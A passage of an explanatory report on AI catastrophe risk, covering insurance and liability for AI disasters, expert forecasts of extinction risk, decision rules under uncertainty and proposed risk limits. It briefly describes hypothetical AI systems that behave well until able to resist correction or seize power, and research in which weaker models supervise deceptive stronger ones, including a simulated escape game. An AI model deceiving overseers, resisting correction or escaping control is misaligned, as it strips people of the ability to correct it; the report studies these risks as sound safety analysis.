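Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same AI model and that the losses would come from a flaw in it. The expected loss is still $10,000 per company, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. If investors charge 8% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, the premium rises to about $90,000. Few companies would pay nine times their expected loss. The example is fairly realistic, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on.

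A limit on each policy protects the insurer from an unlimited loss, but victims bear any damage above the limit. An AI catastrophe therefore fails the tests for insurability that require independent losses, limited losses and affordable premiums, even if someone can estimate its probability.

### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than about $50 billion. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, was in this range. It cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, but estimates put the insured losses at only $400 million to $1.5 billion. Insurers could have covered more of the loss if their customers had bought more insurance.

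Private insurers are expected to offer virtually no cover above $50 billion. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital beyond what they expect to pay out, but Trout roughly estimates that this capital supports $30–45 trillion of cover. An insurer that spent its share of the capital on an AI disaster could not pay later claims, such as those from a hurricane.

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 showed how insurers can respond to a loss they had not foreseen. Before then, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards many excluded it, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Trout contrasts this with nuclear accidents, which insurers knew about and priced fairly well. An AI catastrophe might come from a danger insurers have already considered, such as an engineered pathogen,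 or from one that nobody has described.

Human extinction is uninsurable for a more basic reason. Nobody would be left to pay or to claim. Trout and colleagues accept this, but think covering smaller disasters with related causes might help prevent extinction, because insurers would have a reason to inspect AI developers and demand better safeguards.

### What insurers sell and exclude

Leung and colleagues mapped the market as of May 2026. They paired 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items (products, older types of policy and exclusions), giving 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination from public material, using AI models to help find sources. They found no public position, or no connection between the threat and the product, in 969 cases. Of the other 461, they coded 243 (53%) as expressly covered, 127 (28%) as silent and 91 (20%) as excluded.

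Cover is silent when a policy neither mentions an AI threat nor excludes it, so an insurer might have to pay for a loss it never priced. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. This is consistent with the 28%, because a few widely held policies can account for most of the exposure.

The 53% probably overstates how much protection insurers offer. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it, without seeing the contract, and they call the result an upper bound. Their count also gives every combination equal weight, regardless of the size of the loss. Only one of the 55 threats is a system-wide failure, the collapse of a model that many companies share. They found no product that covers the combined losses.

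The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company advertises the broadest cover, for 44 of the 55 threats. Trout works there, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that insurance can make AI safer. Standalone AI policies pay at most $50 million, which is 0.1% of the losses from a $50 billion disaster.

Other insurers are withdrawing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the Insurance Services Office that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues coded as removing cover for 39 of the 55 threats. Regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover several kinds of AI catastrophe even without a specific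 AI exclusion.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon gave the Financial Times a reason for this caution. He said insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not easily price an AI supplier's mistake that created "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

An exclusion is weak evidence that a threat is likely. Some insurers cover many of the threats that others exclude, and an insurer may exclude AI because it does not know how many of its customers use it. Cover also does not match the record of incidents. A companion study by Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records may miss drift, since a model that slowly gets worse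 rarely makes the news, but the mismatch is still a reason not to treat the availability of cover as a measure of danger.

### Companies that could not pay

Insurance matters for safety partly because a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is the value of a million lives at the $10 million each that Jones used. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it has, so it expects to pay $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

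A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to society and $50 million to the company. If it cost $1 billion, a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it. The company would also be financially indifferent between causing $10 trillion of harm and causing $100 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. For this reason, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in Noema that ordinary liability cannot regulate uninsurable risks.

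Trout is less worried about judgment-proof companies. He asked which AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that private insurance could cover for one company. In 2025 he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if investors gave them more money. His figures are now old. He valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

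He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders do more to distort safety decisions, and he doubts that chief executives would behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He may be right about a $20 billion loss, but he chose that figure because insurers could cover it, and a $10 trillion claim would bankrupt every company on his list.

### Punitive damages for near misses

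In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make companies pay before such a disaster, by letting courts add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of a much larger one.

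The company in the example expects to escape about $9.9 billion of liability. To make it bear that amount in advance, the damages for each near miss would have to be

Punitive damages = $9.9 billion ÷ probability of a near miss

If the chance of a near miss is 20%, the damages are about $50 billion, which the company can pay. If the chance is 5%, they are about $200 billion, and the company is judgment-proof again. In this case, the remedy works fully only if the chance of a near miss is at least about 10%.

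Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them, and that it will probably not deter enough when a catastrophe would come without warning. One example would be an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction.

Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. He proposes tying damages closely to how much the precautions that prevent the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That is sensible, but a court would need to know a great deal to apply it. For the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a judge would have to estimate how likely the same failings were to cause a catastrophe, without an insurance premium to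 consult.

American law would also have to change. Weil says it currently requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He wants developers to be liable even without proof of carelessness. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem more directly. But his own concession supports his critics' position when near misses are rare, because a regulator can require a safeguard before anything has gone wrong.

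### Compulsory insurance and government cover

A government could also require AI developers to buy insurance. According to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework includes a requirement that grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Trout prefers a requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

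Compulsory insurance would add little to the money available for victims. If the company in the example bought $20 billion of insurance on top of its $100 billion in assets, the expected payment to victims would rise only from $0.1 billion to $0.12 billion. The stronger argument for requiring it is that members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to inspect one another. American nuclear operators set up such a system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, sharing incident data, inspecting one another's plants and offering discounts for good performance. Serious incidents then declined sharply, although government regulation and better engineering may explain part of the decline.

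Nuclear power also provides a model for government cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million of a claim, the nuclear industry collectively pays about $13 billion more, and the government covers losses beyond that. If the same limits applied to a $10 trillion AI disaster, the government would cover more than 99.8% of the losses. That sum is about a third of annual US output, and a disaster that wrecked the economy would also reduce the tax revenue needed to pay for it.

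Government cover can make companies less careful. After 2001, a federal scheme brought insurers back to terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the loss. They prefer the system for nuclear accidents because the industry pays a substantial share of the loss before the government pays.

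Trout suggests charging developers a premium based on the risk they create, even for disasters that no insurer could cover. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, and the government could spend the revenue on safety. If the 0.1% risk in the example were yearly, the fair premium would be $10 billion a year, a tenth of the company's value. The company would then have a strong reason to buy the $1 billion safeguard, since halving the risk would save it $5 billion a year.

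Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The contract needs a measurable trigger, such as the strength of an earthquake. Leung and colleagues find no accepted trigger for AI, because the length of an outage, for example, may have little to do with the damage it causes.

### The warning from cyber insurance

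In a 2025 paper that Trout cites, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff use the history of cyber insurance to argue that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent. Critics of regulation by insurance complain that insurers underprice risks to win customers, fail to coordinate with one another, and encourage box-ticking that reduces legal liability more than danger. Trout and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in cyber insurance, where companies may suppress the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

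Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced large attacks fairly well. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, but insurers in the American market still paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims that year. He attributes the heavier losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic.

This reply does not fully answer the warning. An insurer can profit by charging enough on average and excluding the worst events, even if it doesn't know which customers are careless and makes none of them safer. Trout admits that good overall prices are little evidence that insurers price each customer's risk accurately.

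Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few enough that a specialist insurer could examine each one closely. But AI, like computer security, faces deliberate attackers and changes quickly, and a developer may replace its models before its policy comes up for renewal. The nuclear record therefore supports trying a mutual insurer, but not as a substitute for regulation.

### What a missing price means

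The lack of insurance against an AI catastrophe does not prove that nobody can calculate the expected loss. If everyone knew that a $10 trillion disaster had exactly a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected loss would be $10 billion, but insurers would still refuse to cover it in full because they could not pay the claim. Insurers also sell policies on risks they can barely estimate, as they do now for AI agents, because a low coverage limit limits their losses if they misjudge the risk.

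To decide whether to pay for a safeguard, a government needs estimates of the loss, its probability and how much the safeguard would reduce it. It can make that decision even if it could not pay $10 trillion afterwards. Insurance premiums would have provided an independent check on the probability, like the one that showed the official nuclear estimate was too optimistic. Without them, a government has to rely more on experts who lose nothing if they are wrong.

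Insurers could still supply part of that check. Suppose an insurer charged $5 million a year for a policy that paid $1 billion if an AI accident caused more than $50 billion of damage. The insurer could afford the claim, and the premium would imply that it put the chance of such an accident at no more than about 0.5% a year. Premiums could not reveal the probability of extinction in the same way. No customer would survive to make a claim, so an insurer could profitably sell extinction cover at any price.

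## Whether the probability of AI catastrophe can be estimated

Without insurance premiums to infer it from, a government that wants to know the probability of AI catastrophe has to ask people for estimates. Thousands have given one, and they disagree enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites two AI researchers at the extremes. Yann LeCun regards the probability as effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

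### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The median estimate among 738 respondents in 2022 was a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each participant answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version covered any future AI advances as the cause, the second covered people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 5% for the first and third versions and 10% for the second. Loss of control is only one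 way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should have been no higher than the first. It may have been higher because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results. The median answer to the first question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the lower quartile was 1% and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

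AI Impacts got replies from only about one in ten of the researchers it contacted. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be 34%, not the 51% found among respondents. Staff at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

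### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore held a tournament from June to October 2022 that also included superforecasters, people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

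Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute put a very similar question to a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asking them to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's median estimates.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
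|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 panel was slightly less worried about the century as a whole than the specialists of 2022. The two groups contained different people, so this does not show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

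Misunderstanding does not fully explain the gap between specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

### What the question does to the answer

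When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they rephrased the question. Phrasing affects experts' estimates less, but their answers to related questions can be hard to reconcile. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 85%.

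The institute's 2026 panel considered a milder event, an AI-driven disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. This implies a chance of about 16% by 2031. The two sets of answers are consistent only if most of the 18 catastrophes would happen at the same time.

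Readers can also misunderstand a forecasting question. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected this after critics pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of their panel would later describe progress as rapid.

Agreement among estimates can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. But the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence about the danger.

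### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024; reposted October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of this risk are guesses that look more precise than they are. They write that an insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but a forecaster has no class of past events that resembles an AI takeover. They add that no theory predicts what advanced AI will do in the way that accepted physics predicts an asteroid's path.

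The remaining basis for an estimate is the judgment of people who have forecast well before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. The usual scoring rules penalize a forecaster very little for saying 1% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent questions, with no disaster in any of them, to show that 1% was too high. Engineers faced the same obstacle with Walske's limits. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because no one would survive an extinction to score them.

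One reply is Phillips-Robins's point that policymakers cannot avoid using probabilities. Commuters who say nobody can know the chance of an attack on the New York subway still take the train, so they must think the chance is small.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because a choice shows only whether the implied probability is above or below a threshold. If a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a safeguard against a $10 trillion disaster, it is acting as if the safeguard would lower the probability by less than 1 in 10,000. Its refusal doesn't show whether it believes the reduction would be 1 in 20,000 or zero, or whether either belief is justified.

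Another reply is to forecast smaller losses, since people would survive to check those forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If their forecasts of smaller disasters prove accurate, that will be some reason to trust their forecasts of larger ones, provided that small and large disasters have similar causes. That condition would fail if a system behaved well until it could seize power.

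AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that nobody knows how well they do on unusual ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" A government choosing a safeguard needs an answer to this kind of question.

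The lack of a theory doesn't justify a low estimate. bgarfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people worry most about the risks they find hardest to analyse. A newcomer might reasonably give several frightening ideas a 10% chance each, then stop worrying about most of them after closer study. The estimate for AI stays at 10% because nobody has been able to study it closely enough. Better understanding would probably make people less worried, with a small chance of making them much more worried, and the 10% already accounts for both possibilities.

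Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates cannot be used to set a large budget. In the corrected version of Jones's model, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the researchers' 10%. But this does not mean forecasting is useless, and Narayanan himself advises the institute on its expert panel.

### When the argument may be wrong

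Very small probabilities have a problem of their own, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. That figure holds only if their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

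If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the result depends almost entirely on how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument were wrong.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Full probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

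In the second row, the full risk is about 1,000 times the stated one. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the full risk. A second, independent argument for safety would lower it far more, because the conclusion would then lose its support only if both arguments were wrong.

The formula cannot supply the figures in the left-hand column. A flaw in a safety proof does not make a harmless activity such as sneezing dangerous, but someone could use the formula to make any such activity look dangerous by saying that the proof might be flawed and that disaster would then be fairly likely. The formula is therefore useful only when there is a separate reason for concern.

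The same correction applies to confident views about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. If his reasoning had a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were 10%, the overall risk would be about 0.5%, at least 50 times his figure. Under the same assumptions, Yampolskiy's 99% would fall to about 95%. Allowing for error in one's own argument therefore moves extreme estimates towards the middle, but has little effect on an estimate that starts at 10%.

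### Writing the scenarios first

An argument can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contend that the main difficulty with AI arises before anyone estimates probabilities, because nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Officials would combine the estimates, and the groups would then repeat the exercise with new scenarios.

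An invented example shows what this could add. Suppose that AI accidents costing $100 million happen once every two years. An analyst who relies on the record would estimate an expected loss of $50 million a year. The writers then add a $100 billion attack on a power grid, which the underwriters give a 1 in 500 chance each year, and a $10 trillion pandemic, which they give a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected loss rises to $1.25 billion a year, 25 times the original estimate. Four-fifths of it comes from the pandemic, the scenario with the least evidence behind it. If the pandemic were ten times as likely as the underwriters estimated, the expected loss would be $10.25 billion a year.

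Carpenter and colleagues take their model from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. In the instructions that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the government specifies the wind speed and the weight of explosive but does not ask how likely the attack is. The precedent therefore supports using underwriters to estimate the size of a loss, but not its probability, which is harder to estimate.

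Detailed stories can also distort judgment, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing to readers. Carpenter and colleagues want rich detail because it shows where a disaster could be stopped. They would keep the underwriters independent of the writers, which should reduce the distortion. That independence would not help with attacks that neither team had thought of, which are the ones a capable adversary would look for.

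A survey question about deaths from any AI disaster doesn't require a list of possible disasters, but the answers don't help in deciding which safeguard to buy.

### Choosing without a probability

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war. Governments still had to decide whether to rearm. One rule for deciding without probabilities is maxmin, which judges each policy only by its worst outcome.

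Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, terrible for most regulation but lists conditions that make it attractive. Two are ordinary expected-loss conditions, in which the worst case is so likely or so harmful that removing it passes a cost-benefit test. The others are that the distribution of outcomes is fat-tailed and that no probabilities can be assigned at all. Even then, Sunstein is wary of using the rule when the precaution would be very expensive or would give up very large gains, as a ban on advanced AI might.

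Brown and Cox recommended a milder rule, robust optimization, for defending against terrorists. It means judging each policy by its lowest expected result across a range of probabilities.

The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a government must decide what to do about a new AI model and thinks the chance that it is dangerous is between 0.1% and 10%.

| Policy | Result if the model is safe | Result if it is dangerous | Expected result at a 10% chance of danger |
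|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Gain of $500 billion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $550 billion |
| Release in stages | Gain of $400 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Gain of $260 billion |
| Ban | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under maxmin, the best policy is the ban, because it is the only one that cannot lose money. Under the rule based on a range, the best policy is the staged release, which gains at least $260 billion on average anywhere in the range.

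That second choice depends on whose estimates the government includes. If the top of the range rose above about 29%, the government would choose the ban under this rule too. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts in which three mathematics professors put the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and some said that too little was known for any estimate. A government that included the three professors' figures in its range would in effect let them decide. It could avoid this by weighting the estimates, but it would then be assigning probabilities again.

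A ban is not always the maxmin choice either. If banning the model led a less careful country to release it first, at a possible cost of $2 trillion, the maxmin choice would be the staged release.

Not knowing the probabilities therefore favours neither caution nor inaction. Both rules exclude an immediate release in this example, but only because the possible loss is so much larger than the extra gain. If a dangerous model could do at most $50 billion of damage however it was released, the range-based rule would lead to immediate release, and maxmin would still lead to the ban.

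The government may not need a precise probability. On the original figures, ordinary expected-value reasoning favours immediate release below a 1.1% chance of danger, staged release from there to about 29%, and a ban above that. It therefore favours staged release whether the chance is 3% or 20%. The harder dispute is around 1%, and the surveys do not resolve it because their figures cover all AI over decades, and the chance for any single model would be lower.

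## Numerical risk limits and company safety frameworks for AI

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on the highest probability they would accept. Walske set such limits for nuclear weapons, and regulators set them for chemical plants and power stations. Some researchers want similar limits for AI, but AI companies mostly base their rules on what a model can do, without stating a probability of harm.

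### Limits with a cost test between them

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives these guidelines for members of the public:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
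| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing more |

The duty in the middle region, called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), is a cost-benefit test weighted towards safety. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites and valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any measure that cost more than this per expected death prevented. Under the guidance, operators had to pay more as the risk approached the upper limit, up to a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit, or £16.5 million. Above the limit, they had to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost".

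HSE combined fixed limits with a cost test because it saw faults in using either alone. Fixed limits can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis puts no ceiling on risk, and HSE believed that society finds some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that belief is worst-case thinking, but HSE's limit for large accidents still permits a small probability of one.

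### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about one industrial area, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

HSE's guidance extends the criterion to other accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For the death of all 8 billion people, the same rule gives

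1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year

This extension is doubtful because it stretches the criterion by a factor of 160 million. HSE wrote that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. Under HSE's limits on individual risk alone, a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of extinction would therefore be on the edge of broadly acceptable, although it is 800,000 times the extended limit.

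The extended limit is also far stricter than cost-benefit analysis would support. It allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year, which is a loss of $100,000 at the $10 million per life that Jones used. A country that enforced the limit might have to give up a cure for a major disease to avoid that loss. Counting another hundred generations would raise the loss only to about $10 million a year. Natural risks exceed the limit too, as asteroids large enough to end civilization arrive at least 8,000 times as often as it would allow.

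### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the most detailed case for limits on the probability of harm from AI. They suggest a form for these limits but do not propose a number. For example, a new system must not increase the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. If companies fix the limit in advance, they cannot decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

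Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Copying would not settle the limit for AI, because existing limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, since no other industry offers comparable benefits.

A limit must also specify what it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch dangers to 30 in 1 million, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If each AI model had a limit of 1 in 1 million, 50 releases a year could carry a total risk of about 1 in 20,000.

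In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. These figures imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

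Russell starts from a stricter limit than the American one for damage to a reactor core, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives as 1 in 10,000 a year. If he started from the American limit and made the same further reduction of 10 to 100 times, he would allow a yearly chance of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million. The size of that reduction is a judgment, and it is small for a disaster that would kill everyone. But a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would exceed even the loosest of these limits, so his conclusion depends much more on his estimate of the danger than on his choice of limit.

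Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, want researchers to estimate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI system, which they call the Compton constant. They named it after Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the first nuclear test because he had estimated a very low chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. They call the story apocryphal and put his figure at less than 3 in 100,000. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper report, gives slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about 90 times lower. Neither figure is a proposed limit for AI. Tegmark's own estimate of the constant is 90%, according to PC Gamer.

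To work towards such an estimate, Engels and colleagues had weaker language models try to supervise stronger ones in games. They considered a gap in general ability at which the stronger player would normally win ten contests out of eleven. Their estimates of successful supervision ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape to 51.7% in a debate. They acknowledge that the games are simplified and that the models behaved deceptively because they were instructed to. The results can therefore be used to compare methods of supervision, but they are a poor guide to the real probability of losing control.

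They also point out that the risk recurs if people have to bring a new system under control at regular intervals. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of permanent failure, the time until the chance of still having control falls to half is

log(½) / log(1 − *p*) × the time between attempts

With one attempt a month, this is about 1,900 years if *p* is 3 in 100,000, but less than six years if *p* is 1%.

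### Showing that a system meets the limit

The main objection to all these proposals is that nobody can show that an AI system complies. The rule of three gives how long a failure-free record would have to be to support each limit with 95% confidence, if the risk stayed constant.

| Number | Basis | Record needed without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 800 billion a year | HSE's criterion, extended to 8 billion deaths | 2.4 trillion years |
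| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion a year | Russell's comparison with a meltdown | 300 million to 3 billion years |
| 3 in 100,000 per attempt | Compton's estimate, as Engels and colleagues give it | 100,000 attempts |

Aviation regulators can gather much better evidence that a risk limit is being met. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit of 1 death per 100,000 flight-hours. Supporting a claim that aircraft meet this limit would take about 300,000 flight-hours without a death, which 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would complete in a month.

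A developer could offer a calculation instead, but Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors judge each step of a disaster, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. Separate assessors would find it harder to aim for a total below the limit. But the total would still be too low if everyone missed a route to disaster, as Sandia's engineers found with fault trees.

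Koessler and colleagues recommend that probability limits inform decisions without determining them. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. Companies can use a probability limit to roughly set each threshold.

### What companies have adopted

Capability thresholds are easier to apply than numerical risk limits because a developer can test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three company policies, found that all three also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

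Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous if criminals cannot access it or software makers have already fixed the flaws. Ignoring these differences resembles worst-case thinking, though it is milder than Cheney's doctrine because crossing a threshold usually leads to more safeguards instead of a ban.

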